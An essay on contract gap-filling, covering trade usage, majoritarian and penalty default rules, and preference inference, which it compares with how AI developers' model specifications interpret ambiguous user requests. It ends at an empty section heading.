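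Bernstein's evidence is a case study of the National Grain and Feed Association, an American trade body that has arbitrated disputes since 1896 and published its arbitrators' opinions since 1902. Members must bring disputes with each other to its arbitrators, and the association can suspend or expel those who refuse. She found that the arbitrators don't let trade usage, course of dealing or course of performance change a written term or one of the association's trade rules, even though they know the trade and so should be better than a judge at recognising its customs.

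This evidence is suggestive, but it can be read in other ways. The association designed its trade rules partly to reflect trade practice, so custom was already in the rules before any dispute began. Members also accept arbitration along with the other benefits of membership, so belonging doesn't show that each of them prefers strict arbitrators. The study does establish that people who understand a trade's customs well may still choose to keep those customs out of arbitration decisions.

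### When does leniency become a duty?

An American court can interpret a seller's repeated acceptance of late payment in three ways. It can treat her conduct as evidence of what the payment term meant all along, which gives the buyer a right to pay late that the seller can't end by herself. It can treat the conduct as a waiver, which means that she gave up her right to insist on the term but left the term in place. Or it can find that the two sides agreed to modify the contract, which again binds them both.

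The difference matters when the seller changes her mind. After a waiver, she can't claim damages for the late payments she accepted, but section 2-209 of the UCC lets her restore the original date for future payments by giving reasonable notice. She loses this right if the buyer has relied on her leniency so much that going back would be unjust. For example, he may have given his own customers an extra ten days in contracts he can't now change.

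Under the UCC's official comments, a single occasion is not a course of performance. Where repeated conduct could be either a waiver or a guide to the contract's meaning, waiver is preferred if that is needed to keep contracts flexible and prevent surprise. This did not help Shell in *Nanakuli*, because the Ninth Circuit held that the preference applies only to ambiguous conduct, and left the jury to decide whether Shell's earlier price protection was ambiguous. A seller who wrote "we are accepting this payment late as a courtesy" on each receipt would have a much stronger case for waiver.

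English law reaches a similar result on different grounds. In *Tool Metal v Tungsten Electric* (1955), a patent owner had stopped collecting certain payments from a licensee during the Second World War. The House of Lords held that the owner could resume collecting them after reasonable notice.

Waiver only partly answers Bernstein's concern. A seller can't be sure in advance how a jury will classify a favour, which may make her less willing to grant one. Waiver also covers only favours between the two parties. If enough other sellers grant the same favour, a court may find a trade usage, which she can't cancel by letter, just as Shell couldn't.

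### Do merchants agree on their customs?

Sometimes there may be no common practice to interpret. In *The Myth Of Trade Usages*, Bernstein (2018) summarises her 1999 study of four American industries in the early twentieth century: hay, grain and feed, textiles, and silk. She chose them because their merchants made similar deals with each other repeatedly over long periods, so customs should have been easy to find. Each industry's trade associations had tried to write its customs down as rules for arbitrators, which should have been quick if merchants had shared the same customs.

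Most of the industries took years to agree on a set of rules. Hay merchants couldn't agree on what a bale was. A large bale in New York was different from a large bale in the West, and some merchants defined a bale by size while others defined it by weight. When someone proposed that merchants request certain freight charges within a "reasonable time", others suggested nine months, fifteen days, or ten days after payment of the freight bills. The textile merchants had worked within three blocks of lower Manhattan for over thirty years, but they needed eighteen years to agree on their rules, which still left out many terms.

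A survey of the grain and feed trade around Amarillo, Texas, in the late 1990s gave similar results. Of the merchants surveyed, 72 per cent said they expected others to follow unwritten practices, but none could immediately name one. After further prompting, 65 per cent gave an example. Half the practices they named were already in the industry's written rules, and most of the rest were maxims such as "my word is my bond".

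These findings count heavily against the idea that whole industries share detailed unwritten rules. They count less against local customs, because the UCC lets a party rely on a practice that is regular in one place. Large bales may well have had a settled meaning among New Yorkers. The merchants on a rules committee were arguing about points on which they differed, and would have had little reason to discuss anything that everyone took for granted. People's difficulty in naming a custom on demand is also weak evidence that none exists, since people often can't state rules that they follow reliably. Price protection on Oahu was the kind of custom that could exist despite these findings, because a few suppliers dealt with the same few contractors for years.

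### How do parties prove a custom in court?

A court could still find the genuine customs if it required good evidence. Bernstein tested this in *Custom in the Courts* (2015) with 173 sale-of-goods disputes from 1970 to 2007, taken from a digest of cases on trade usage. She asked lawyers in the cases for documents and obtained a significant part of the record on the usage in 63 cases. For another 40, the published opinion described the evidence. She used the remaining 70 only to see what kinds of issues came up.

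In 68.4 per cent of the cases where a court found a usage after trial, the only evidence of it was testimony from the parties or their employees. Witnesses from outside the two businesses testified in at most 31.5 per cent of these cases, and not all of those witnesses were experts. Across all 103 cases with information on evidence, parties offered a trade code or similar publication in 11 per cent, and courts admitted one in 6 per cent. Nobody in any case presented statistics on how often merchants followed the practice.

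In one Montana case, the question was whether sellers customarily gave a warranty on used combine harvesters. One of the seller's employees, who had worked with farm machinery for forty years, answered "no". Another described the company's own policy and agreed that it was pretty much standard in the trade. The court found that the usage existed.

Published cases are not a random sample of disputes, as Bernstein acknowledges. In about three quarters of her cases, only one side offered evidence of a usage, while the other argued that the law didn't allow such evidence. Thin evidence is more acceptable when nobody contradicts it, and a witness with forty years in a trade may be right. Her count may also miss some of the stronger evidence. She reports that parties pointed to specific transactions by other businesses in only six cases, all about whether extra terms in one side's standard form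 were customary. Those six don't include *Nanakuli*, which is in her sample, even though the Ninth Circuit described Chevron's 1969 price protection for a competitor. Despite these limits, her cases show that courts often accept a custom on the word of someone who benefits from it.

### What would good data show?

Better data would not always solve the problem, as Bernstein shows with an invented example. A seller agrees to deliver 100 bales of hay a month at $50 a bale. The market price suddenly rises, and he delivers only 85. He claims that custom allows any delivery within 20 bales of the stated quantity, and produces a study of 100 similar contracts. In a third of them the buyer accepted 80 bales, in a third 100, and in a third 120.

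A court would probably find that he had proved the custom. But the merchants in the study may have trusted each other to make up shortfalls later, so a buyer who accepted 80 bales one month received 120 the next. Each buyer would still have received 100 a month on average, and the seller would not have had to count out exactly 100 every time. The seller in the lawsuit does not plan to make up the shortfall. If the market price is now $70, he can sell the missing 15 bales elsewhere and gain $300 at the buyer's expense.

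To distinguish these explanations, the court would need to follow each pair of merchants over several months and see whether short deliveries continued when prices rose. It would also need to know what the contracts said. Computer manufacturers, for example, often buy components under contracts that let them vary the quantity. Most deliveries in that industry might therefore differ from month to month, even if the industry had no custom of ignoring a fixed quantity. Hewlett-Packard estimated the price difference between fixed and flexible contracts at 15 per cent, so a buyer who got flexibility under a fixed contract would get something that others paid for.

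A model trained on the hay seller's 100 deliveries, without their prices or order, would also wrongly predict that buyers don't mind receiving 80 bales.

### The case for using custom anyway

*In Defense of the Incorporation Strategy* (Kraus and Walt, 1999) replies that the cost of courts' mistakes about custom has to be weighed against the cost of drafting. When courts ignore custom, parties must spend more on writing out their terms. The better system is the one with the lower combined cost of drafting and judicial error, provided it costs no more to run.

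Suppose that relying on custom saves $50 in drafting on each of 1,000 contracts, and that courts later misread five of them at a cost of $8,000 each. Custom saves $50,000 and the errors cost $40,000, so it is worth using, though it would not be with seven errors. Kraus and Walt accept that reading contracts literally would probably produce fewer mistakes, but they expect custom to save more than the extra mistakes cost. They also argue that legislators could amend the UCC to reduce the mistakes without giving up custom altogether. They suggest that people in the trade could testify that a practice was a favour and was never meant to be legally binding.

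Bernstein doubts that relying on custom saves drafting costs. If parties were leaving things unwritten because courts would fill the gaps from custom, many of the cases she studied should have involved gaps. Only 9.9 per cent did, and none concerned a remote contingency. More often, one side was using custom to reinterpret a term that looked clear. In five of the six trials where a usage competed with the plain meaning of a term, the court accepted the usage or indicated that the lower court should. Parties then need to exclude each unwanted custom by name, which may add more to drafting costs than custom saves.

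The shortage of gap-filling cases is ambiguous evidence, because parties who agree on a custom have no reason to go to court over it. Bernstein finds this explanation hard to reconcile with the number of disputes about the meaning of ordinary trade terms. Neither side has measured how much drafting parties avoid by relying on custom, and Kraus and Walt themselves describe the debate as a contest between empirical intuitions.

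Drahozal's *Commercial norms, commercial codes, and international commercial arbitration* looks at merchants in international trade, who can choose where to arbitrate and under whose rules. Arbitration institutions compete for their fees, so if merchants disliked decisions based on custom, some institutions should have attracted them by excluding it. But the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce require arbitrators to take account of trade usages in all cases, and many of its leading competitors have similar rules. International arbitrators are often generalists, so they have more to learn from evidence of custom than a panel of grain merchants does.

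Drahozal accepts that this evidence isn't conclusive either, because businesses may choose an institution for its reputation or location and put up with its rules on custom. He found much less support for relying on the parties' earlier dealings with each other. This finding fits Bernstein's distinction, since a favour is most likely between two businesses that know each other. It fits less well with the UCC, which ranks the parties' own conduct above trade usage. That conduct is more specific to the parties but also more likely to be a courtesy, so a court should ask why they acted that way before ranking it higher.

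### Why can't behaviour separate goals from mistakes?

A court can at least ask the seller why she accepted late payment. A machine that only observes behaviour has to work out both what people want and how well they pursue it, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it can't do so from the behaviour alone. Two descriptions of Alice, the person in the vase examples, illustrate the problem:

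- Alice wants the vase intact and always chooses the best action for her goal.
- Alice wants the vase broken and always chooses the worst action for her goal.

Both Alices walk round the vase every time. The second description is absurd, but nothing in her behaviour rules it out.

In the general version, a planner p is whatever turns a person's reward function R into her policy π, including all her biases and errors. The observer knows π and wants to find a planner and reward function for which p(R) = π. Reversing both always gives another pair that fits, just as two minus signs cancel. Any other reward function can fit too, because the planner could ignore it and produce π regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible state, so watching her for longer wouldn't help.

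When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. In any reasonable programming language, reversing the goal and the planner adds very little to the program, so the two Alices are about equally simple. A third description, in which Alice wants nothing and just follows her policy, is close to the simplest possible. A realistic description is probably longer, since it has to specify which of her actions were mistakes and how large they were. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claim about reversal as a theorem, but they offer the claim about realistic descriptions as a conjecture, supported by arguments.

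RLSP avoids the problem by assuming that Alice is noisily rational. The vase example shows how much depends on this. If β measures how reliably she chooses the better path and w is how many points she loses by walking over the vase, she takes the clear path with probability:

1/(1 + e^(−βw))

How often she takes the clear path depends only on the product of β and w. She takes it about 98 per cent of the time if w is 4 and β is 1, if both are 2, or if w is −4 and β is −1. RLSP in effect sets β to 1. Suppose the robot could move one more box, worth 3 points, by going through the vase. It should go round if w is 4 and through if w is 2. If w is −4, it should break the vase even without the extra box.

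Nobody seriously believes the last version, so a designer can safely exclude it. The choice between 4 and 2 is harder, and it matters whenever the robot must weigh the vase against something else. People's mistakes also aren't always random. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A model that allows only for random errors would count part of that effect as a preference.

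Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredients normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree, so the result doesn't make preference inference hopeless. But the agreement has limits, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A designer who picks a model of rationality therefore partly determines which preferences the robot will infer, before it has observed the room.

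### The messy room and the air

Even a good model of Alice's choices will mislead a robot that doesn't know what else she had to do. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so the mess doesn't show how clean he would like it to be.

Some invented numbers show how large the mistake could be. Suppose a tidy room is equally likely to be worth 3 points or nothing to Bob, and cleaning it would take time worth 5 points to him at work. If he is noisily rational, there is an 88 per cent chance that he leaves the room messy if he cares about tidiness, and a 99 per cent chance if he doesn't. The mess therefore raises the probability that he doesn't care from 50 to only 53 per cent. But a robot that doesn't know about his work, and assumes he would lose nothing by cleaning, expects a mess with a probability of 5 per cent if he cares and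 50 per cent if he doesn't. When it sees the mess, it concludes with 91 per cent confidence that he doesn't care.

The first robot would probably offer to clean the room, since this would take little effort from Bob. Past behaviour shows whether something was worth the effort to the person who would have had to do it, and a machine is often useful because it reduces that effort. Similarly, when the seller who can't afford to lose a customer accepts late payment, this shows only that she would have lost more by objecting.

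*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* describes another limit, using the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. People want it there, but nobody arranged for it, and it remains in spite of human action. Nothing Alice did would have removed the oxygen, so RLSP learns nothing from its presence, just as it learns nothing from the far-away vase. This hardly matters for a household robot, which can't do much to the atmosphere, but it could become important for more capable systems.

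The officious bystander test in English law would easily handle the oxygen example. If a bystander asked whether the carrier may use up all the air in the room, both parties would answer "of course not" without thinking about past behaviour. The example therefore shows a limit of inferring preferences from what people did, and a machine with general knowledge about human needs could avoid that limit.

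### Whose wishes does a shared room record?

RLSP models one person, Alice, but most rooms and trades have many people in them. "Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" suggests looking for the conditions that all of them respected, which would not settle what to do where they disagreed.

Suppose two people share an office thermostat, and each person's unhappiness grows with the square of the distance between the temperature and their ideal. The best compromise is then the average of their ideals, weighted by how much say each person has. If the thermostat is set to 20 degrees, both people could want 20, they could want 18 and 22 and have an equal say, or they could want 19 and 23 and the first could have three times as much say as the second (0.75 × 19 + 0.25 × 23 = 20). A robot that keeps the temperature at 20 would serve a shared wish in the first case but favor the more powerful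 person in the third.

Trade customs raise the same question. Bernstein points out that in some trade associations, merchants buy one day and sell the next. They have a reason to support rules that are fair to both sides, because they don't know which side they will be on. Where members always buy or always sell, the rules may favour whichever side wrote them. Her point is about written rules, but it seems to apply at least as strongly to unwritten customs, since nobody has to vote on those.

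In a hypothetical town, one large shop buys from 200 small farms and always pays 60 days late. Because the practice is regular and every farmer expects it, it could meet the UCC's definition of a trade usage, although no farmer ever had a real opportunity to refuse. Under the official comments, commercially accepted usages are even presumed reasonable. Courts can refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair, but under the UCC trade usage is relevant to that decision too. A judge who relied mainly on local practice to assess the shop's terms would be judging the shop partly by its own conduct. Evidence of what farmers accept from other buyers, where they have a choice, would be more informative.

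### Preferences adapted to poor options

The farmers in this example would presumably like to be paid sooner. In other cases, people's wishes change to fit what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster named this adaptive preference formation in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The book's title comes from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster asks why satisfying people's wants should be the standard of justice if a lack of options has already shaped those wants.

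In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen describes a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, that asked widows and widowers about their health. Among the widowers, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows. Sen argues that the widows were badly deprived but had learned to expect so little that they didn't report it. Anyone who distributed medical help according to these answers would have given most of it to the men.

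In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. Afterwards they asked the local authorities for clean water, electricity and a visiting health worker. Nussbaum concludes that a society should guarantee everyone certain basic capabilities, such as being able to live in good health, whether or not people currently ask for them.

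But a lack of complaints doesn't prove that someone's preferences have adapted. The women may have wanted clean water all along and seen no point in asking. An observer who is too quick to diagnose adaptation could also override people who know their own lives much better. Elster's partial test is that a preference that has adapted to a lack of options tends to reverse when the options change, while one formed by trying both alternatives tends to last. If someone prefers the countryside only until she can afford to live in a city, her preference had probably adapted.

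Neither a single observed state nor a long-standing custom can provide this test, because both show what people did with the options they had. The robot in Bob's room could at least offer to clean it and see what he says. In the shared office, it could ask the two people separately what temperature they would choose, though the person with less say may have got used to the cold by then and answer accordingly.

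## Should a gap be filled with what most people would have wanted?

Asking people what they want is less useful to a court, because a court usually hears about a gap only once the parties are in dispute. By then, each has a reason to remember wanting whatever now suits them. If neither the contract nor the surrounding practice answers the question, the court needs a general default rule. The standard way to choose one is to ask what the parties would have agreed if they had considered the question when they made the contract, which is known as the hypothetical bargain.

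In *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), a fire destroyed a hall after its owner had agreed to hire it out. Justice Blackburn excused the owner from providing another, reasoning that people making such contracts would generally have wanted this condition "if it were brought to their minds". *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project* (Schwartz and Scott, 2016) describes how the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes later applied the same idea to damages. Unlike the officious bystander test, the hypothetical bargain also covers terms that the parties would have agreed to only after negotiating.

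The economic case for a majoritarian default, a rule that matches what most parties in the same position would have chosen, is that it saves drafting costs. For example, if goods are destroyed before the buyer takes possession, American law generally leaves the loss with the seller. Suppose 1,000 pairs of firms would each have to spend $50 to write a clause on this point, and 800 of those pairs want the rule that the law already supplies. The default reduces their total drafting costs from $50,000 to $10,000, because only the 200 pairs that want a different rule need to write a clause.

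### The same rule for everyone?

An untailored default applies the same rule to everyone, such as giving every buyer 90 days to report a defect. Schwartz and Scott point out that wheat is perishable and machines are not, so wheat traders and machine makers would probably want different periods. A tailored default fits the particular parties. The law can tailor the deadline by requiring notice within a "reasonable" time. A court can then decide that a complaint on day 89 was soon enough in one industry and too late in another, but the buyer can't be sure which applies until the court rules.

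Some rules fit each contract without requiring a judge to decide what is reasonable. If a seller fails to deliver, the usual formula for damages is the market price minus the contract price, so the court needs to know only those two prices. A buyer who agreed to pay $50 for a bale of hay now worth $70 gets $20, and a buyer who agreed to pay $65 gets $5. Schwartz and Scott argue that most of the default rules courts have created are either formulas like this or rules about the process of contracting, such as the rule that an acceptance takes effect when the accepting party mails it.

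### When the minority's rule is cheaper

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), objected that the rule most parties want may not be the best default. That depends on who will opt out of each rule and what opting out costs them. Suppose sixty pairs of parties prefer rule A and forty prefer rule B:

| | Default A | Default B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs who want the other rule | 40 | 60 |
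| Loss to each if they keep the default | 15 | More than 5 |
| Cost to each of opting out | 20 | 5 |
| What they do | Keep it | Opt out |
| Total cost | 600 | 300 |

Under default A, the forty pairs put up with a rule they dislike, because getting rid of it would cost more than keeping it. Under default B, the sixty pairs all write rule A into their contracts, at 5 each. The minority's rule is therefore the cheaper default, even though more people have to opt out of it. In general:

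cost of a default = Σ min(loss from keeping it, cost of opting out), summing over all pairs who want another rule

The result would reverse if the forty could also opt out for 5 each, because default A would then cost only 200. More generally, the majority's rule is cheaper whenever everyone who dislikes a default would opt out and opting out costs every pair the same. The case for majoritarian defaults is therefore strongest among similar parties with similar access to lawyers. Opting out can also have drawbacks beyond the lawyer's fee. Schwartz and Scott note that a buyer who asks for an extensive warranty may make the seller suspect that she will be careless with the product.

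### How much would a lawmaker need to know?

Schwartz and Scott mainly criticize the professors and lawyers who draft model laws such as the UCC, and their criticism covers only rules for contracts between businesses. In their example, drafters want a default rule on how electronics manufacturers and retailers can end their contracts. Two thirds of the manufacturer-retailer pairs prefer one rule, which is worth 100 to each pair, and the rest prefer another.

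If the minority's rule is worth 220 to each pair that wants it, the drafters should choose it, because for every three pairs it produces 220 and the majority's rule produces 200. But if the minority would also gain 50 from the majority's rule, that rule produces 250 and becomes the better choice. If instead the minority's rule is worth 175 to them and the majority's rule would leave them 50 worse off, the minority's rule is better, with a total of 175 compared with 150.

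Opting out complicates this further. If the minority can write in their own rule for 30, they will, and they will keep 145 of the 175. The majority's rule then produces 345 for every three pairs, compared with 175 under the minority's rule, or 315 if the majority can also opt out for 30. Schwartz and Scott's arithmetic still favours the minority's rule here, but it omits the benefit the minority would get from writing in their own rule. The slip doesn't damage their main argument that drafters would need all these figures for every industry and would have to keep updating them.

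Schwartz and Scott concluded in *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law* (2003) that a useful default rule for firms has to be simple, apply in very few situations, work well in very different circumstances and depend only on facts that courts can easily establish. In *Obsolescence* (2021), they add that a rule can be efficient when a lawmaker creates it but persist after the problem it solved has changed.

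Drafters of contract law often tell parties to act "reasonably" instead of choosing a specific rule. Schwartz and Scott object that this saves firms little, because they can write that word themselves at almost no cost, and a lawsuit about what was reasonable can be expensive. Firms do use such terms, but usually alongside specific ones. A franchise contract may list many exact duties and then require the franchisee to use "best efforts". The list gives a court some idea of what the parties were trying to achieve, which a general law can't do.

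Schwartz and Scott think courts have done better than drafters because courts test their rules on one trade after another. A court might fill a gap in a contract between makers of car parts, and a later court might try the same rule on makers of copper pipe. If firms in many trades keep leaving the gap, they evidently accept the rule, since firms that dislike it write their own term. For example, courts had created an implied warranty that goods were of merchantable quality, but manufacturers began to disclaim it in the 1930s.

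However, a gap that nobody fills is weaker evidence of acceptance than this account suggests. In the example with rules A and B, the forty pairs keep default A although each loses 15 by doing so. Someone reading their contracts would find no clause rejecting A and might conclude that everyone was satisfied.

### Could each person have a different default?

In *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data* (2014), Ariel Porat and Lior Strahilevitz propose another way to deal with parties who want different terms. Lawmakers or firms could use data about people's characteristics and past choices to predict which term each person would want. If someone died without a will, for instance, the law could divide the estate the way similar people divide theirs, instead of applying one formula to everyone.

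Such predictions wouldn't have to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose a system assigns each of the hundred pairs to rule A or rule B and is right 90 per cent of the time in both groups. It misassigns six pairs who want A, who opt out at a cost of 5 each, and four pairs who want B, who lose 15 each. The total cost is 90, compared with 300 under the best single default. With an error rate of e in both groups, the total is 900e, so personalised defaults would be cheaper, before counting the cost of the data, whenever the system was right more than two thirds of the time.

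That calculation depends on past choices showing what people want. They may only show what people could afford or had time for, as Bob's messy room did. A person who doesn't know which default applies to her also can't decide whether to opt out, and looking it up takes effort even when the prediction is right. Finally, a term that suits a particular customer may not be one the seller would have accepted at the same price.

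### Filling gaps about price

All these approaches assume that each pair of parties has a term that would make them jointly better off. Ben-Shahar (2009) argues in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules* that for some gaps no such term exists. If a contract leaves out the price, every extra dollar for the seller is a dollar less for the buyer. The parties have no shared preference for a court to follow, and their failure to agree may be why the contract has a gap.

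In *Oglebay Norton v Armco* (1990), two large companies had a long-term contract for shipping iron ore, and its pricing formula stopped working. The Ohio courts found that anything from $5.00 to $7.44 a ton would be reasonable. They set a price within that range for past seasons and ordered the companies to negotiate over later ones. Ben-Shahar thinks a court in this position should copy the bargain the parties would have struck, which means favouring whichever side had more bargaining power. If the carrier could have captured three quarters of the $2.44 range, the court would set the price at $6.83 rather than at the midpoint of $6.22.

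He compares this to a parent who tells a child to mow the lawn without saying whether that includes the back garden. If more than one reading is reasonable, the child should follow the parent's, because the parent could have dictated the details. The parent can then give short instructions and still get what they meant.

This seems unfair as a rule for contracts, and Ben-Shahar acknowledges that unequal bargaining power is hardly desirable. But he argues that a rule favouring the weaker party would achieve little, since the stronger party would write its own term into the next contract. He also argues that courts already take some account of bargaining power when they decide what price is reasonable. He would even apply the idea when a court strikes down an illegal term. If a lender charged 40 per cent interest and the legal limit was 24, the court would reduce the rate to 24 per cent rather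 than to a market rate of, say, 12, so the lender would risk nothing by asking for 40.

The claim of futility depends on opting out being easy, and it applies only to future contracts. The weaker party in the present dispute still benefits if the court fills the gap in its favour. Some gaps that look like pure conflicts have an efficient answer. Ben-Shahar gives the date of payment as an example of a term that usually just moves money from one side to the other. But suppose a shop that can borrow at 5 per cent a year owes $10,000 to a farmer who borrows at 12 per cent. Waiting 60 days for payment costs the farmer about $197 and saves the shop about $82, so both could be better off if the shop paid at once in return for a slightly lower price.

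### Gaps that the parties meant to leave

Parties sometimes know that a term is missing and write that it is "to be agreed". Ben-Shahar (2004), in *'Agreeing to Disagree'*, argues that a majoritarian default is wrong here because each side kept the right to refuse a compromise. A penalty default, which imposes a term at least one side dislikes, doesn't fit either. But treating the deal as void would throw away everything the parties did agree on.

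Ben-Shahar proposes that either side should be able to enforce the contract, but only on the terms most favourable to the other side. Take a lease that leaves the rent open, where a reasonable rent is between $3,000 and $5,000 a month. A majoritarian default might be $4,000. Under his rule, a tenant who wants to enforce the lease has to pay $5,000, and a landlord who wants to enforce it gets only $3,000. The unwilling side cannot complain of being forced into a bad deal, because it gets the best terms it could reasonably have hoped for.

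Courts have sometimes done this already. In a 1961 California case, a landowner had agreed to sell 16 acres of a 450-acre property for $50,000, but the parties had not settled which 16. The owner then backed out. The court let the buyer enforce the sale, but only for a plot the owner chose.

The rule protects people who have already spent money in reliance on a partial agreement. A tenant who has bought $20,000 of shop fittings for the building may prefer paying $5,000 a month to losing them. If neither side wants the deal on the other's best terms, both can walk away, as they presumably intended. Ben-Shahar would keep majoritarian defaults for parties who left out an ordinary term to save the trouble of writing it. His approach requires a court to know why the contract has a gap, which is harder to tell when the contract is simply silent than when it includes the words "to be agreed".

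### A starting point for the parties' own decision

Stone defends majoritarian defaults without claiming that they are efficient. In her view, a contract is the parties' joint attempt to decide what is fair between them, and they have more right to decide this than a court does. If a court filled gaps with its own idea of fairness, the parties would negotiate with the judge's likely opinion in mind. A default based on typical parties shows them what is usually fair without prejudging anything unusual about their own relationship. They can use it as a neutral starting point when a problem the contract doesn't cover comes up, and fall back on it if they can't agree.

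A default that serves as a starting point can therefore be less accurate. It only has to be reasonable for the typical case, while a lawmaker who wants to minimise costs needs all of Schwartz and Scott's figures. Stone's example is the UCC rule that fills a missing price with a reasonable price at the time of delivery. In a competitive market, a court can use the market price, whether or not the parties would have agreed to it.

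Stone would often have the court decline to enforce an agreement when the gap is too particular to the parties for a neutral answer. In *Varney v Ditmars* (1916), an employer promised an architect an extra $5 a week and a "fair share" of the year's profits if he finished three projects. New York's highest court held that the promise of a share was too vague to enforce. Stone thinks this was right, assuming the employer acted in good faith, because the architect had apparently not agreed to do the work for the $5 alone. She also supports the decision to set a price in *Oglebay Norton*, because the companies had invested heavily in their relationship and clearly meant to continue it whatever the exact price.

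Stone and Ben-Shahar disagree most clearly about powerful parties. If the large shop that buys from 200 farms left the payment date out of its contracts, Ben-Shahar would probably favour a late date, because the shop could have insisted on one. Stone warns that the usual term in such a market may reflect the powerful side's interests, and that a farmer who expects a court to apply it will negotiate from a weaker position. Her account seems better suited to gaps the parties might still settle themselves, while his more accurately predicts what the shop would write into its next contract.

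Her defence also has difficulties. If half the parties in a trade want one rule and half want its opposite, no party is typical. And judges see only the contracts that lead to lawsuits, which may distort their idea of the usual case.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Autonomy Defaults in Contract Law* (2024) outlines a theory in which the purpose of a default determines how easy it should be to change. Parties should be able to opt out easily of rules that only reflect what most people want, but the law should make it harder to opt out of rules that protect vulnerable people or keep someone from exploiting their future self.

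### One answer for many users

An AI developer faces a similar choice when many people type the same words for different reasons. The assistant often can't tell who they are, so it needs a policy for answering all of them. That policy works like a default rule, because a user who wants something else can say so.

*Claude's Constitution* sets out the policy Anthropic wants its Claude models to follow. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to identify "the most plausible interpretation" of what people want, taking requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably doesn't want its argument rewritten.

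The constitution also covers background desiderata, the "implicit standards and preferences a response should conform to" even if the user never states them. For example, a programmer probably wants Claude to keep using the same programming language. Askell and colleagues point out that users might not mention such preferences even if asked about their ultimate goals.

The constitution's advice on fixing bugs is closer to choosing the default that is easiest to opt out of than to choosing what most users want, even though "most plausible" sounds like a majoritarian standard. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one a user asked about, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. Suppose 60 of 100 users would like the extra fixes and 40 would not. If Claude makes them anyway, each of the 40 might spend ten minutes finding and undoing the changes, for a total of 400 minutes.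 If Claude only mentions the bugs, the 60 can each reply "fix those too" in half a minute, for a total of 30 minutes. The minority's preference is the better default because the majority can opt out of it so easily.

For requests that could be harmful, Askell and colleagues suggest imagining everyone who might plausibly send the message in that context and asking which response would be best overall. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, because the harm would be so great. It can help with others even if most senders have bad intentions, because the answer could do little harm. This method weighs harms against benefits, much as Schwartz and Scott weigh costs against benefits, and a majority vote would give the wrong answer in both cases. The method also has to count harm to outsiders, who cannot opt out.

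OpenAI's Model Spec, which guides its own models, has a similar scope. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, says the Spec is meant to work across "the incredibly broad range of queries that users ask". The Spec covers instructions that leave out details, and it tells models to respect the "letter and spirit" of what people ask while controlling side effects. When OpenAI released an earlier version, it explained that most of the document consisted of guidelines that developers and users could override, which makes them default rules in the legal sense. Anthropic's constitution also has a few immutable rules, called hard constraints, that no instruction can change.

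A developer can also tailor the answer to what the user reveals. In what appears to be an early version of the Spec, OpenAI wanted its model to withhold shoplifting methods from someone who simply asked for them, but to list common ones if the user said they ran a small shop and wanted to know what to look out for. A thief could tell the same story, but OpenAI accepted that risk and treated such cases as misuse by the user, not as a fault in the model. That seems reasonable for shoplifting, where the harm is limited and many shopkeepers need the information. The same policy would be much riskier for a request about explosives, because anyone can claim to have a good reason.

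Tailoring by judgement also makes behaviour less predictable and harder to check, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge. They still generally prefer good judgement to strict rules because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, agrees that models have to follow implicit requests and the spirit of their rules for the system to work well. But he worries that a sufficiently capable model could reason from the spirit of a rule to something its authors never intended, as the robots do in Isaac Asimov's fiction.

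Developers can also ask the public directly. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes an exercise in which about 1,000 American adults, chosen to be roughly representative of the country, voted on rules for a chatbot or proposed their own. This is much better evidence of what most people want than a developer's guess. But a vote on a rule doesn't show how much the rule matters to each person, or how easily those who are outvoted could get a different answer by asking for it.

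## When is it better to fill a gap with a term the parties would not want?

A majoritarian default lets most people say nothing. Ayres and Gertner, who showed that the minority's preferred rule can be cheaper, also proposed penalty defaults, which set terms a party would not want so that it has a reason to raise the subject before signing. They argued for such rules when the parties may know something that a court would find expensive to discover, or when one party may know something that the other needs.

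### Telling the court

Under American sales law, a court will fill in a reasonable price if the contract leaves it out, but it generally won't enforce a contract that leaves out the quantity, which amounts to a default quantity of zero. In a sale of hay, for example, a court can learn the price from the market, but the number of bales the buyer wanted depends on her barn, animals and plans, and she and the seller could have written that number down in seconds.

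The parties might still leave the quantity out of their contract, because taxpayers pay for part of any trial. Suppose it costs the parties $5 to agree on a quantity and write it down. One contract in 100 leads to a dispute about quantity, which costs the parties $300 and the public $2,000. Leaving the quantity out then costs the parties an expected $3, which saves them $2, but it costs the public an expected $20. If courts refuse to enforce any contract that lacks a quantity, the parties will write one in. *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale* (Adler, 1999) summarises the reasoning that a rule of non-enforcement can penalise both parties, which encourages them to leave fewer gaps for a subsidised court system to fill.

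### Telling the other party

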